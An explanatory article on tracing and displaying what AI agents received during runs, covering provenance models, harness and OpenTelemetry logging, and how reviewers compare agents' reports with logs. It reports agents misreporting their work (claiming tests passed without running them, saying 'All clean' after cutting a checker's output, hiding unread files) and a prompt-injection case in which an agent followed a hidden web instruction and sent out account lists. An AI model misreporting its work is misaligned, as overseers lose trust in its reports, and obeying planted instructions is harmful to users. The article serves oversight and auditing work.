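# Tracing the data behind an AI agent's actions with records people can view

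## What it means to trace an agent's information

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading what they return and acting on the results. A company might use one to answer customers' letters using a set of policy documents, or to fix a bug in a program. Tracing an agent's information means keeping a record, which a person can open and read, of what reached the model during a run, where each piece came from, and which of the agent's statements and actions depended on it. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it, may need this record to explain a decision to a customer. A reviewer needs it to check the agent's work.

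### How an agent run works

Software called the harness assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls the model outputs and returns the results to it. The context is the complete input to one model call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on a programmer's own machine.

Say the user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. Codex precedes that request with model-specific instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message about file permissions and network access, any standing instructions the user has configured, and a note of the current folder. The model then outputs either a final answer to the user or a tool call. In Bolin's example, it outputs a call to a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the call and its output to the input, and queries the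 model again with the longer input. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model writes its final answer.

A person who typed one sentence has seen only a small part of what the model received. Each context normally contains all of the previous one, so a web page the agent read at step 3 can still affect a sentence it writes at step 90. But when the conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces the input with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far. This list includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

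The recorded sequence of one run, with its inputs, tool calls, results, messages and outputs, is a trace.

### Provenance and the human-viewable mirror

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it. The standard vocabulary for it predates language-model agents. *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards consortium W3C, has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

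In the Codex example, the README text and the closing message are entities, and each model call or tool call is an activity. W3C's term "agent" is broader than "AI agent" because it covers people, organisations and software, so Codex and the programmer who set it to work are both agents. W3C's model also allows one agent to act on behalf of another that keeps part of the responsibility.

PROV also names the relations between these types, and it separates using something from deriving from it. In one of its examples, an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but the finished picture does not derive from it. Similarly, a document can enter an agent's context without affecting the answer, and the order of events does not show whether it had an effect. *Soei* (2026), which applies PROV to sessions of coding agents, reports that timing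 alone cannot establish which session produced a given version of a file, or whether another session later used it.

A complete provenance record may still be of little use to a human reader. To make it useful, the operator needs a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the content the agent received, with its time and address, and a human-viewable mirror, which is a display the software builds from that snapshot. A link to the live page is a poor substitute because the page may have changed, and the agent may have received something that looks different from what a browser shows. For example, Bolin's README reached the model as raw text with its HTML formatting tags still in it, whereas someone who opened the file on a code-hosting site would normally see the formatted page.

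The practice as a whole has no settled name. It combines data provenance, software observability (logging what a running program does) and the design of displays that put a source next to a statement. *Human--AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) covers several of these areas together: the PROV family, PROV-AGENT, which stores an agent's prompts and decisions as nodes in a provenance graph, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for logging calls to generative models. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the same retrieved passage is called "evidence" in citation research, "context" in retrieval research and "taint source" in security. Anyone looking for tools or standards has to search under all of these headings.

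### Four questions about one decision

Suppose an insurer's AI agent must decide whether a customer's policy covers damage from a burst pipe. It searches a store of 400 documents and retrieves passages from three: the customer's 2024 policy, the 2026 policy that replaced it, and an internal memo about reducing payouts for water damage. The agent refuses the claim and cites clause 12 of the 2026 policy.

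All 400 documents were available to the agent, as its permissions and the state of the store on that day show. This evidence matters most when the complaint is that the agent overlooked something.

What entered its context? Passages from three documents. The harness handled them, so it can record them exactly.

What did it cite? Clause 12, as anyone can see from the answer.

To find out what changed the agent's output, someone has to rerun the decision without the memo, because neither the answer nor the log shows this. They will probably need several runs, since the model's answers vary. If the agent now pays the claim it had refused, the memo changed the outcome, even though the agent never cited it.

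A list of sources under an answer usually covers only the citations, but readers can easily mistake it for an account of what the agent relied on. Whether a source influenced an answer is also a separate question from whether it supports the answer. Wang and colleagues keep the two apart throughout their survey: a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Clause 12 may be good grounds for refusing the claim even if the memo was the deciding factor.

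### Instrumented, inferred and declared links

A display that connects an answer to its sources relies on links, which Wang and colleagues sort by how they were made. The software records an instrumented link during the run. Codex, for instance, stores each tool call and its result under a shared identifier, so anyone with the log can pair them. An inferred link is a judgement that a person or a model makes afterwards, such as one based on the insurer's re-run without the memo, or a checker's verdict that clause 12 supports the refusal. A declared link is the agent's own assertion, such as its citation of clause 12.

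Declared links are the weakest because the only evidence for them is text written by the model being checked. The agent may cite a passage that does not support its claim or that it did not use. Wang and colleagues put the agent's written reasoning in the same class, since a model can act on an item in its memory without mentioning it.

Instrumented links are much firmer, but they establish less than people tend to want. The log can show that the memo reached the model, but not that the memo was accurate or that the decision would have been different without it. Similarly, when several agents work together, a log records that one agent sent another a message, while the claim that this message caused the failure remains an inference and needs its own test. For this reason, Wang and colleagues object to a single accuracy figure for a record that mixes the kinds of link. A buyer can ask a vendor,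 for each link on the screen, whether the software recorded it, somebody judged it or the agent asserted it.

### Why the agent's own summary cannot replace a record

Most runs end with a message in which the agent describes what it did, but early proposals advised against relying on the agent's account. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggested that companies show users a ledger of the agents' actions and the inputs agents receive from tool calls. It warned that asking an agent to justify itself afterwards would probably produce confabulated reasoning. A month later, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined activity logs as one of three ways to make agents visible, alongside agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. Their logs would hold selected inputs and outputs, including what tools returned, so that investigators could trace a harm back to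 its source. They wanted the level of detail to depend on the risk of the work, because a log can reveal a great deal about the person the agent is working for. Both texts set out options and open questions at a time when there was little field data on how agents report their own work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls. They compared each agent's final message with the log of its calls, which is written by the harness rather than the agent. A language model split the message into claims, rules matched the claims to logged actions, and a model adjudicated the claims that the rules could not match. On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

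The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. Compared with the real logs, its lists had an F1 score of 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented items. From this, the researchers estimate that a reader of the report recovers about a fifth of the log, though they tested only a model, not people.

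The difference in length between reports and logs explains much of both numbers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, so a sentence about a dozen edits counted once, and four claims could cover at most 7% of a 59-action log. Even a report that listed four actions perfectly would have an F1 score of only 0.13 against that log. Readers also don't want a report that lists every file search. The figures are good evidence that a run cannot be reconstructed from its report, but they don't show how often reports are wrong.

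Reports were almost as complete in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code as in the rest (a difference of 1.6 percentage points), so reviewers can't treat an incomplete report as a warning sign. In the 2,327 sessions that had a stated plan, a log and a report, the further the agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log, so reports help reviewers least when the agent strays most.

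Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but the adjudicator's verdicts often disagreed with their own. They judged 99 claims by hand without seeing those verdicts and found support in the log for 36%, while the adjudicator had found support for 67%. Agreement, corrected for chance, was very low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The errors mostly favoured the agent, since the adjudicator accepted 37 claims that the human coding rejected and rejected only 7 that the human coding accepted. They therefore draw no conclusion from the adjudicator's overall count, which put 35.3% of claims as unsupported. They keep the one-in-eleven figure on the grounds that a lenient adjudicator would tend to overstate how much a report mentions. That seems reasonable, but the failure is a caution for anyone who plans to have a model check an agent's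 claims against its log, because every such verdict is an inferred link.

In the hand-coded cases, logs made it possible to check agents' reports against their actions. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but its log contained only commands that inspected an earlier automated build.

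All of this concerns coding agents, and 82.9% of the sessions came from one product, Claude Code. Of the other datasets considered, one stored screen actions and coordinates but none of the agent's words, and another was not processed in time. The proportions for an agent that handles insurance claims or contracts are unknown.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs in its test scenarios. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. People can detect this kind of error by checking whether each required file appears in a log of file reads, which requires no judgement about meaning.

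Catching other errors requires the tool's actual output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that cut a code checker's output down to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and told the user "All clean." The line shows that the checker finished and changed nothing, but the checker may still have found errors and left them unfixed. The paper proposes that reports include their evidence, which would have let the user see that line next to the claim.

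## Recording what the agent received

A reviewer can compare an agent's report with a tool's output only if software saved that output during the run. Afterwards the output may be gone, because web pages change, databases update, and a harness doesn't have to keep the context once the model has answered. The operator therefore has to decide before the run where to copy the output and what to record with each copy.

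### Where to make the copy

| Capture point | What a record made there contains | What it lacks | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Each context, tool call and result, with the user and permissions behind it | What a program does once a tool call has started it | The operator, or the vendor of a ready-made agent |
| Tool server | The request, the answer and the version of the source | What the harness did to the answer afterwards | Whoever runs the tool |
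| Network proxy or gateway | Model and tool traffic that passes through it | Local tools, local searches and traffic that takes another route | Usually the operator |
| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections | Which agent or request a process was serving | Whoever administers the machine |
| Model provider's logs | The request as it arrived, and the response | Where the text came from and what the tools did | The provider |

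The harness is the best main place to record what the agent received because its code assembles every context and starts every tool call. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, advises copying the context just before the harness sends it, the only moment when the complete text exists in one place.

Harness records are less informative once a tool call starts another program. If the agent runs a script that opens six files and contacts a server, the harness has only the command and the text the script printed. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a system that combines agent logs with operating-system records, and warns that a logged command doesn't even prove that the process ran. The operating system handles the process, the files and the connection, so a record made there can include all three. But that record doesn't show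 which of the agent's requests led to them. And if a sub-agent (an agent started by another to do part of its work) shares a process with its parent, the process number can't show which of them was responsible.

Records from the operator's machine also can't show what happens on a remote one. When a tool runs on another company's server, the operator's records contain the call, the answer and a network connection. Only the server's log can show which version of a database row the tool read. Matching that log with the harness's log requires both to include the same identifier for the call.

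A gateway is a server that an organisation places between its applications and the models they use. It can record many teams' model calls without changes to each application. However, in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) says that a gateway alone doesn't give a complete agent trace, because planning, retrieval and tool work inside the application never pass through it. This limit is credible because vendors have little reason to understate what their product covers.

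The provider's logs are a poor fallback because the provider decides how long to keep them. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default for API customers is 30 days, and customers on zero-data-retention terms have no logs to consult. An operator should check its own contract, but a complaint made two months after a decision could easily arrive after the logs have been deleted.

Most operators should record the agent's inputs in the harness, add operating-system records if the agent can run commands, and ask for server logs if an outside tool supplies data that changes.

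### What to save for each item

An item is any piece of content that enters the agent's context, such as a web page, retrieved passage, query result or message. The examples below are invented and continue the case of the insurer's agent and the burst pipe.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Content as delivered | The policy file exactly as the document store returned it |
| Source address and version | Household policy 2026, revision 7 |
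| Retrieval time | 14 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Query | "burst pipe water damage exclusions" |
| Identity and permissions used | Claims agent, acting for claims handler 112, read-only access to policies |
| Content hash | A 64-character SHA-256 value |
| Truncation or conversion | PDF converted to plain text; pages 1–20 of 44 passed to the model |

A content hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. If one character of the file changes, so does the hash, so a reviewer can use it to check that a saved copy hasn't changed. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, so it can't replace the copy. The software should compute the hash before converting the data. ExecWeave, for instance, may tidy the structured data it stores, and a hash of the tidied version won't match a hash of the data as it arrived.

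The query can explain why an agent missed a document it had permission to open, since different wording might have found it. Darinor also warns that when an agent works under an employee's login, every log entry carries the employee's name, so the record should name both the agent and the person who delegated the task.

The operator needs to save some facts only once per run, including the configuration and the versions of the model, harness and tools. If an agent handled a type of claim correctly last week and gets it wrong today, these are the first things to compare.

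### Saving the assembled context

The model often receives something different from what the tool returned. Suppose the 2026 policy has 44 pages, the harness passes on the first 20, and an exception to clause 12 is on page 31. A reviewer needs both the tool's result and the model's context to see that the harness removed the exception. A reviewer who has only the result will think the agent ignored the exception, while one who has only the context will think the policy doesn't contain one.

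The context also includes text that no tool returned during the run, such as standing instructions, tool definitions and entries from the agent's memory. The sources of those memory entries may already be missing. The order of the blocks is also worth saving, so that the rebuilt context matches what the model received.

Saving every context whole can take a lot of storage, because each one normally repeats the previous one. In an invented run of 60 model calls, the first context has 21,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) and each later context has 2,000 more than the one before, so the last has 21,000 + 59 × 2,000 = 139,000. The average is 80,000, so saving all 60 contexts whole means storing 4.8 million tokens.

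But the 60 contexts contain only 139,000 tokens of distinct text. The harness can save each block of text once, under its hash, and write an ordered list of the blocks each call used. This takes about one thirty-fifth of the space. If the opening context is one block and each later call adds one more, the 60 lists have 1,830 entries in total. At 32 bytes per hash, they take up less than 60 kilobytes. ExecWeave can store content by hash.

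The amount saved depends on how the harness divides the text. If it puts the current time into a single 21,000-token opening block, that block changes at every call, and the total rises to about 1.4 million tokens. Smaller blocks avoid this. The harness should save a hash of each complete context so that a reviewer can check that the rebuilt version matches exactly. It must also save the output of the last call separately, because no later context contains it.

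Even a complete copy may contain parts nobody can read. Codex's shortened conversations include an encrypted item, and the earlier contexts are the only readable record of what that item replaced.

### Four capture systems and what they cost

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) puts the recording code inside the agent's program. A programmer adds one line above each tool function, and the software saves the inputs and outputs whenever that function runs. A wrapper around the model saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. The software joins these records into a graph that uses W3C's PROV relations, so a user can query it to trace a decision back to the prompt and data that went into it.

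Their test case imitates a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics simulation scores the options for each layer, an agent picks one, and its choice feeds into the next decision, so one error can spread through the whole part. The evaluation consists of five example queries, including one that finds the prompt behind a surprising choice at layer 2. The researchers don't measure overhead or check how complete the records are. One query is meant to show how a decision influenced later steps, but the graph can only list the steps downstream of the decision, not which of them it changed.

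*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) also records from inside the agent, but it wraps the agent's functions automatically, so nobody has to edit the agent's code. It logs function calls, exchanges with the model, and contact with outside systems such as websites and databases. However, the wrapper stores only a summary of each function's arguments and result. For a database query, it logs the query's structure and the number of rows returned, so a reviewer can see that a search returned 14 rows but not what they contained.

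AlSayyad and colleagues claim minimal overhead but report no measurements. Their software also lets the agent carry on when logging fails. That suits debugging, but an operator who needs evidence of payments or deletions may want the harness to stop instead. (A different system with the same name, which *AgentTrace* (2026) describes, analyses the logs of multi-agent systems to find the root cause of a failure.)

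*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's activity from outside the agent's program. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One probe copies messages between the agent and the model at the encryption library, where the text is still readable. Others log when the agent, or any program it starts, launches a process, opens a file or makes a network connection. The software then links the model's responses to these system events by checking which process started which, whether an event followed a response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the same file names, addresses or commands appear in both. These links are inferred, although the researchers describe them as definitive.

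The AgentSight paper describes a test in which an agent was told to build a program whose README led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence as 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model identified an attack. This shows that the record was good enough to follow one known attack, but the paper doesn't report how often the second model raises false alarms on harmless runs.

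They also timed the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with recording and three times without. Recording added 3.4% to the time for exploring a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. The paper's headline figure of less than 3% is the average of these three increases.

The slowdowns measured for ExecWeave are much larger than AgentSight's, but the two systems were tested on different kinds of work. Zheng and colleagues timed AgentSight with a real agent, which spends part of its time waiting for the model. Wong and Chen tested ExecWeave's portable collector, which checks the running processes and connections at intervals, on three workloads made up of file operations and short-lived processes, with no model. The median increase in running time was 408.8% on the shortest workload, which normally took less than a tenth of a second,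 85.2% on the next and 62.3% on the longest, which normally took about four seconds. Because the tests differed so much, these figures don't show that AgentSight is the lighter system, and an operator has to measure the slowdown on its own tasks.

Checking at intervals also misses short events. Wong and Chen tested the collector on a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds. It detected the process in 18 of 30 runs when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 runs when it checked every 500 milliseconds. If a process is missing from such a record, that is therefore weak evidence that it never ran.

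A missing process can also lead to a false link. ExecWeave links an agent's command to a process only if exactly one suitable process appears within a few seconds. But when Wong and Chen left the true process out of the test data and kept one lookalike, the software could link the command to the lookalike. They label every such link as inferred and non-causal, which seems right. Their only end-to-end test with a real agent framework was one run with four model calls.

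### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring data, and several commercial tools for tracing agents support it. Its basic record is the span, which describes one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the fields for these operations. In the April 2026 version, the normal fields for a model call include the model's name, its settings, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped. For a tool call, they include the tool's name and an identifier.

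The span includes content only if the operator turns this on. By default, it leaves out instructions, input messages, outputs, tool arguments and results, search queries, and retrieved documents. OpenTelemetry makes this text optional because it is large, often sensitive, and may need different access rules from ordinary monitoring data. These are good reasons, but the default record can't show what an agent received.

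The setting that records prompts and completions is easy to miss. Greptime (2026), a vendor's guide, shows one line of code that turns on OpenTelemetry recording for OpenAI's Python client, with a comment that prompts and completions need a separate setting. A team that copies only that line gets a timeline of model calls without their text.

Turning on content capture still leaves gaps in the record. The format for retrieved documents requires only an identifier and a relevance score, so a valid record may omit the passage. The field for a tool's result covers only successful calls, but an error message can also enter the context and affect what the agent does next. The recording software may shorten messages, and the conventions define no field for marking the ones it shortened.

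For production systems that handle sensitive or very large content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. The operator can supply a function to upload the content. This function should run even for spans that the monitoring system doesn't keep, which matters because many systems save only a sample of their traces. It can also change the messages, for example to remove personal data, and the span may then contain the changed version. Unless the function marks its changes, a reviewer could mistake the edited text for what the model received.

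The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI. Wang reports that this repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026 and that content capture was still optional. Darinor considers the fields for model calls settled enough to build on, but their formal status was still "Development". An operator can use the conventions if it saves the version number with each trace and keeps its most important evidence in fields it defines itself.

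### How missing records show up later

A log that stores only web addresses doesn't preserve what the agent read, because pages can change. The insurer's reviewer might follow the link to clause 12, find different wording, and conclude that the agent invented its quotation. A saved hash would show that the page had changed, but the reviewer would need a saved copy to see the original wording.

When a sub-agent goes unlogged, the parent's trace contains a request and a finished answer with no searches or file reads in between. This can easily happen with a system like PROV-AGENT, which records only the functions and models that someone has wrapped. If every sub-agent has its own run identifier and the parent's trace includes it, a missing run is easy to find. The operator can also compare the token counts in its traces with the provider's bill, since an unlogged sub-agent still uses tokens.

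Truncated log entries often stop mid-sentence or share exactly the same length. The reviewer has to find out whether the harness cut the text before the model received it or the logging software cut only its own copy. If only the logging software cut it, the agent received the missing part and may have ignored it. An input token count from the provider that is well above the length of the saved context suggests that the log lost text.

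Logs that record a call but not its result may be the most misleading. They show that the agent ran a search or a test, how long it took, and that it finished without an error. In the earlier "All clean" case, such a log would seem to confirm the report because it would show a completed check without the checker's output.

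## Showing people what the agent saw

After the operator saves what the agent received, a reviewer needs a way to read it. Displaying the web page as a browser draws it may not show what the agent received, because agents often work from other forms of the page. *Build agent-friendly websites* (Kulikowski and More), Google's guidance for web developers, lists three main forms: screenshots, HTML (the code from which a browser draws a page) and the accessibility tree (an outline of the page, including its headings and buttons, that browsers build for screen readers and similar aids). Agents also receive text that software has extracted from a page, and structured data from a site's programming interface.

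### One page in three forms

Suppose the insurer's agent opens a repair firm's quote for the burst pipe. On the screen, a claims handler would see the heading "Repair quote 5518", the price £1,240 with a line through it, and £980 beside it. Below that are a button to accept the quote, a gear icon, a closed section called "Terms" and an expiry date. The page code, in this invented example, is:

```
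<h1>Repair quote 5518</h1>
<p><span class="old">£1,240</span> <span>£980</span></p>
<button>Accept quote</button>
<button class="gear"></button>
<button aria-expanded="false">Terms</button>
<p hidden>Drying equipment costs £310 extra.</p>
<p>Valid until 21 March 2026.</p>
```

This is the accessibility tree, in a simplified version of the format that the browser-control software Playwright uses:

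```
- heading "Repair quote 5518" [level=1] [ref=e1]
- paragraph [ref=e2]: £1,240 £980
- button "Accept quote" [ref=e3]
- button [ref=e4]
- button "Terms" [ref=e5]
- paragraph [ref=e6]: Valid until 21 March 2026.
```

A simple text extractor, which only removes the tags, would produce this:

```
Repair quote 5518
£1,240 £980
Accept quote
Terms
Drying equipment costs £310 extra.
Valid until 21 March 2026.
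```

An agent that reads the page's code or extracted text may report a full cost of £1,290, which includes a £310 drying cost hidden in the closed "Terms" section. The handler, who sees only £980, could easily think the agent invented the rest. An agent that reads the accessibility tree never receives the drying cost, because browsers leave hidden elements out of that tree.

The old price causes a different problem. A separate style file draws the line through £1,240, so nothing in the tree or the extracted text marks that price as withdrawn. The only clue in the code is the class name "old".

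### What each form adds and leaves out

A screenshot is the closest to what a person sees. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use tools for Claude and Gemini work mainly from screenshots. Such an agent receives only the part of the page inside the window, so it may have to scroll to find a button further down.

Some harnesses also draw numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model can answer "click 5". *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, reports that these labels overlap on dense pages such as calendars and make the screenshot unreadable to the model. The reviewer therefore needs to see the labelled screenshot, because a clean one would hide the likely cause when the agent picks a wrong date.

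Page code includes content that people can't see on the screen, such as hidden text and anything outside the window. It contains the addresses of pictures but not the pictures themselves. It's also very long. In Vardanyan's example, a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 330 workplace tasks. GPT-5.1's input averaged 6,720 tokens per step with the tree and 56,653 with HTML. Few reviewers will read that much code, so a display that just prints it is accurate but not very useful.

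The accessibility tree gives each element a role, such as "button", and usually a reference that the agent can use to click it. It leaves out most of the styling and depends on how well the site's developers labelled their pages. Playwright's *Vision Mode* gives the example of a gear icon with no name, which the model can identify only from a screenshot. *Region4Web* (2026), which describes a method for condensing these trees, also lists dependence on labelling among its limitations. The tree shows even less of pages that draw their content on a canvas, an area that a program paints like a picture. Vardanyan names Google Sheets and Figma as sites where the individual cells or shapes don't appear in the tree.

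The model may not get the whole tree. Playwright's *Snapshots* describes options that return one branch, stop at a chosen depth, or return only the matches for a search, with dots in place of skipped content. Another option writes the tree to a file instead of returning it to the model, so a display built from those files could show a reviewer pages that the model never received.

Extracted text loses layout and pictures, and often links, and it may include hidden text, depending on the extractor. One extraction of Web Directions' *AI Engineer Melbourne 2026*, a conference page written for agents, kept the descriptions of three data files but dropped their names and addresses. An agent working from that text would know a file of speaker profiles exists but not where to find it. Conversion can also change characters. One conversion of the paper by Enomoto and colleagues has "ally" in several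 places where the original has "a11y", a common abbreviation for accessibility.

JSON, a text format for structured data, often contains codes where a page for people would have names. In a record from Sessionize, a service that conferences use to manage their programmes, a talk's speaker is a 36-character code and its room is the number 61337. The start time has no time zone. The record also marks the talk as accepted but not confirmed, which a public programme might not show. A reviewer who sees only the finished programme will find it hard to understand why the agent left out the speaker's name or called the talk provisional.

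Many agents receive several forms of input at once. The harness in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) gives the model both the tree and a numbered screenshot, along with a warning that an element in the tree may be missing from the screenshot. A display that shows only the screenshot would leave out part of the input.

The best form also depends on the model. In tests by Enomoto and colleagues, switching from the tree to HTML raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 55.8% to 73.3% at its high reasoning setting, but lowered the smaller gpt-oss-20b's from 46.4% to 27.6%. Their HTML included layout details such as which elements cover others, and they suggest that stronger models used these to avoid clicking on covered buttons. An operator that follows their advice to match the form to the model may change the form whenever it changes the model, so the record has to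 include the form used at each call.

To save space, a harness can show the model past pages as only the differences between one page and the next. For nine past steps, this cut the average input in the same study from 39,011 tokens to 13,670. The reviewer should then see those differences. If the display also rebuilds the full earlier pages, it should label them as reconstructions.

The choice of form matters more for some tasks than for others. In *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a test of web agents on old and new site designs, annotators judged that visual content was needed or helpful for 59 of 231 goals, about a quarter. One goal was to find the colour of a camera adapter. A reviewer who could see the product photo would think a wrong answer careless, even if the agent had received only text that didn't mention the colour.

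### Three ways to build the mirror

The display stores the page's address, and the reviewer clicks on it to open the live page. This takes almost no resources, and the reviewer can see whether the publisher has since corrected the page. It's reasonable for a quick check just after the run, before the page has had much time to change. But even then, the site may have served the agent something different from what the reviewer sees, such as a test to keep out automated visitors.

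A redesign can change the agent's input even when the facts stay the same. Ishmam and Marino applied six designs to one shop's data and found that, depending on the design, the accessibility tree averaged from 769 to 3,069 tokens and the elements an agent could click or fill in averaged from 4.4 to 34.7 per page. A public web archive helps only if it has a copy of the page from when the agent visited, and it can't reproduce a page that depended on the agent's login or search.

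**Saving a screenshot beside the agent's input.** The software takes the screenshot during the run, so later changes to the site don't affect it, and the reviewer sees a familiar page with its layout intact. Playwright can also record a copy of the page before and after each action, along with a strip of screenshots. According to Playwright, a person can step back and forth through the actions and open and interact with the saved pages. This is very helpful for working out why a click failed.

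In Playwright's default setup for agents, the model receives an accessibility tree. A screenshot of the same page is produced by different code, perhaps at a slightly different moment. In the quote example, the screenshot would show the line through £1,240, but the tree doesn't include that line. The screenshot is evidence of what a person could have seen at that time, and is evidence of what the agent received only if the harness sent that same screenshot to the model.

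**Rendering the saved input** means formatting the exact text or image from the saved context for reading. The display might indent a tree, put JSON fields in a table, or show the numbered screenshot at full size. Only this method ties the display to what the agent received, because the display has no other source. If the harness cut a page after 20 sheets, the display ends there too. The reviewer can also check the saved input against its hash. The other two methods start again from the page, so their displays can differ from the input without anyone noticing.

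The result is often ugly, but formatting it can reintroduce the original problem. For example, if the display opens saved HTML in a browser, the browser hides the drying cost again and may fetch current pictures from the web. A safer display prints all the text the model received, marks the parts a browser would hide, and loads nothing from outside. For structured data, it can put a speaker's name next to the code if it marks the name as an addition.

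Most operators should use the rendered input as the main view and put a screenshot beside it for orientation. The screenshot needs a label showing whether the agent received it.

### Separate versions for agents and people

Some publishers now deliberately offer agents a different version of their content. A common starting point is llms.txt, a short plain-text file for agents that lists what a site contains and where to find it. Other sites provide pages in Markdown, a simple text format, or data that programs can query. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this normal through a "dual-layer" web, in which content for people and content for agents exist side by side during a transition to publishing for agents first.

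The two versions can differ from the first line. The Markdown version of TestDino's *Playwright Trace Viewer Online*, a software documentation page, opens with a note telling the reader to fetch an index of the whole site before exploring further, followed by a block of program code. The version for people starts with an ordinary introduction. An agent that fetched the index first would have followed an instruction that a person on the normal page never saw.

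Web Directions, which runs technology conferences in Australia, publishes conference information for people and for agents from one dataset. People get a website with a schedule and speaker pages. Agents get an llms.txt file, a longer plain-text file listing every session and speaker, three JSON files, and a search function. They can also connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools, which gives them nine tools for looking up sessions and speakers. Web Directions' *A conference, also for agents* explains that one internal system republishes all of this within seconds of an edit, and claims that the agents' data therefore never diverges from the people's version.

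The claim goes too far, although a shared dataset does remove the most common cause of drift, which is two teams editing two copies. The same article explains that the website and the data service are separate systems so that each can change at its own pace. A redesign could remove a field from the website but leave it in the JSON, or a programmer could change how one version handles cancelled talks. To save time, a browser or server can also reuse a temporary (cached) copy of either version, which might be out of date. Web Directions gives no measurements of how often its versions agree.

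The delay between versions can be much longer elsewhere. A conference might update its website immediately but rebuild its text file for agents only once a night. At 10:15 the organisers move a talk from room A to room B, and at 11:00 an agent sends an attendee to room A. A reviewer who opens the website finds room B and blames the agent, although the agent repeated its source correctly.

Two versions can also disagree when neither is out of date. AI Engineer gives agents the dates June 28 to July 2 for its 2026 World's Fair, a conference in San Francisco, but its printable schedule for people starts on June 29. The dates differ probably because the agents' version includes Sunday's orientation evening as "Day 0".

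Outsiders can exploit differences between what an agent receives and what a person sees, and the two versions can also become different over time without anyone intending it. The snapshot therefore has to come from the version the agent fetched and include that version's address. AI Engineer's *data and MCP guide* makes this easy by listing separate addresses for the guide itself and for the interactive page for people. A reviewer can open both to compare them, but only the guide itself could explain what an agent did after reading it.

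### One record for several kinds of reader

An engineer looking for a bug may need the complete input to a model call, while a compliance officer may only want to know whether the agent sent a letter. If the operator keeps a separate log for each of them, the logs can become inconsistent.

Sema4, which sells a platform for running agents, says in *The dual-lens model* that its platform records each significant action once and displays it in two ways on the same page. The summary uses phrases such as "Run completed" or "Sent reply via Gmail", with the person or agent responsible, the time and the result. Each entry opens to show the technical details, including the prompt and response, the tool's output, changes to files, and the state before and after the action. A separate switch shows the model's written reasoning.

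A third view, for auditors, adds a certificate and a risk rating. In the version this documentation describes, the tab is enabled only for runs that began from a "work item", the platform's term for a managed task.

Both views helpfully draw on the same entry, so a reader can get from the summary to the evidence in one click. But the summary leaves out details. For example, "Sent reply via Gmail" doesn't show what the reply contained. The list also covers only the last 24 hours by default. The "Failures only" filter includes actions that the platform blocked under a policy, although the vendor warns customers in its documentation not to confuse these with errors. The vendor reports no test of how well the summaries match the details.

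### Checking the mirror against the context

The operator can test any of these displays with a fidelity check, in which software compares the text in the mirror with the saved context and flags any text that appears in only one.

1. Take the item's text from the context of the model call, not from the original page or the tool's result.
2. Read the text from the finished display, as the reviewer would see it before clicking anything. Reading it from the file behind the display would miss errors in the display itself.
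3. Even out spaces and line breaks, but leave numbers, punctuation and capital letters alone.
4. Match the lines and count repeats, so that a line that occurs twice in one place and once in the other gets a flag.
5. List every unmatched line and where it appeared.

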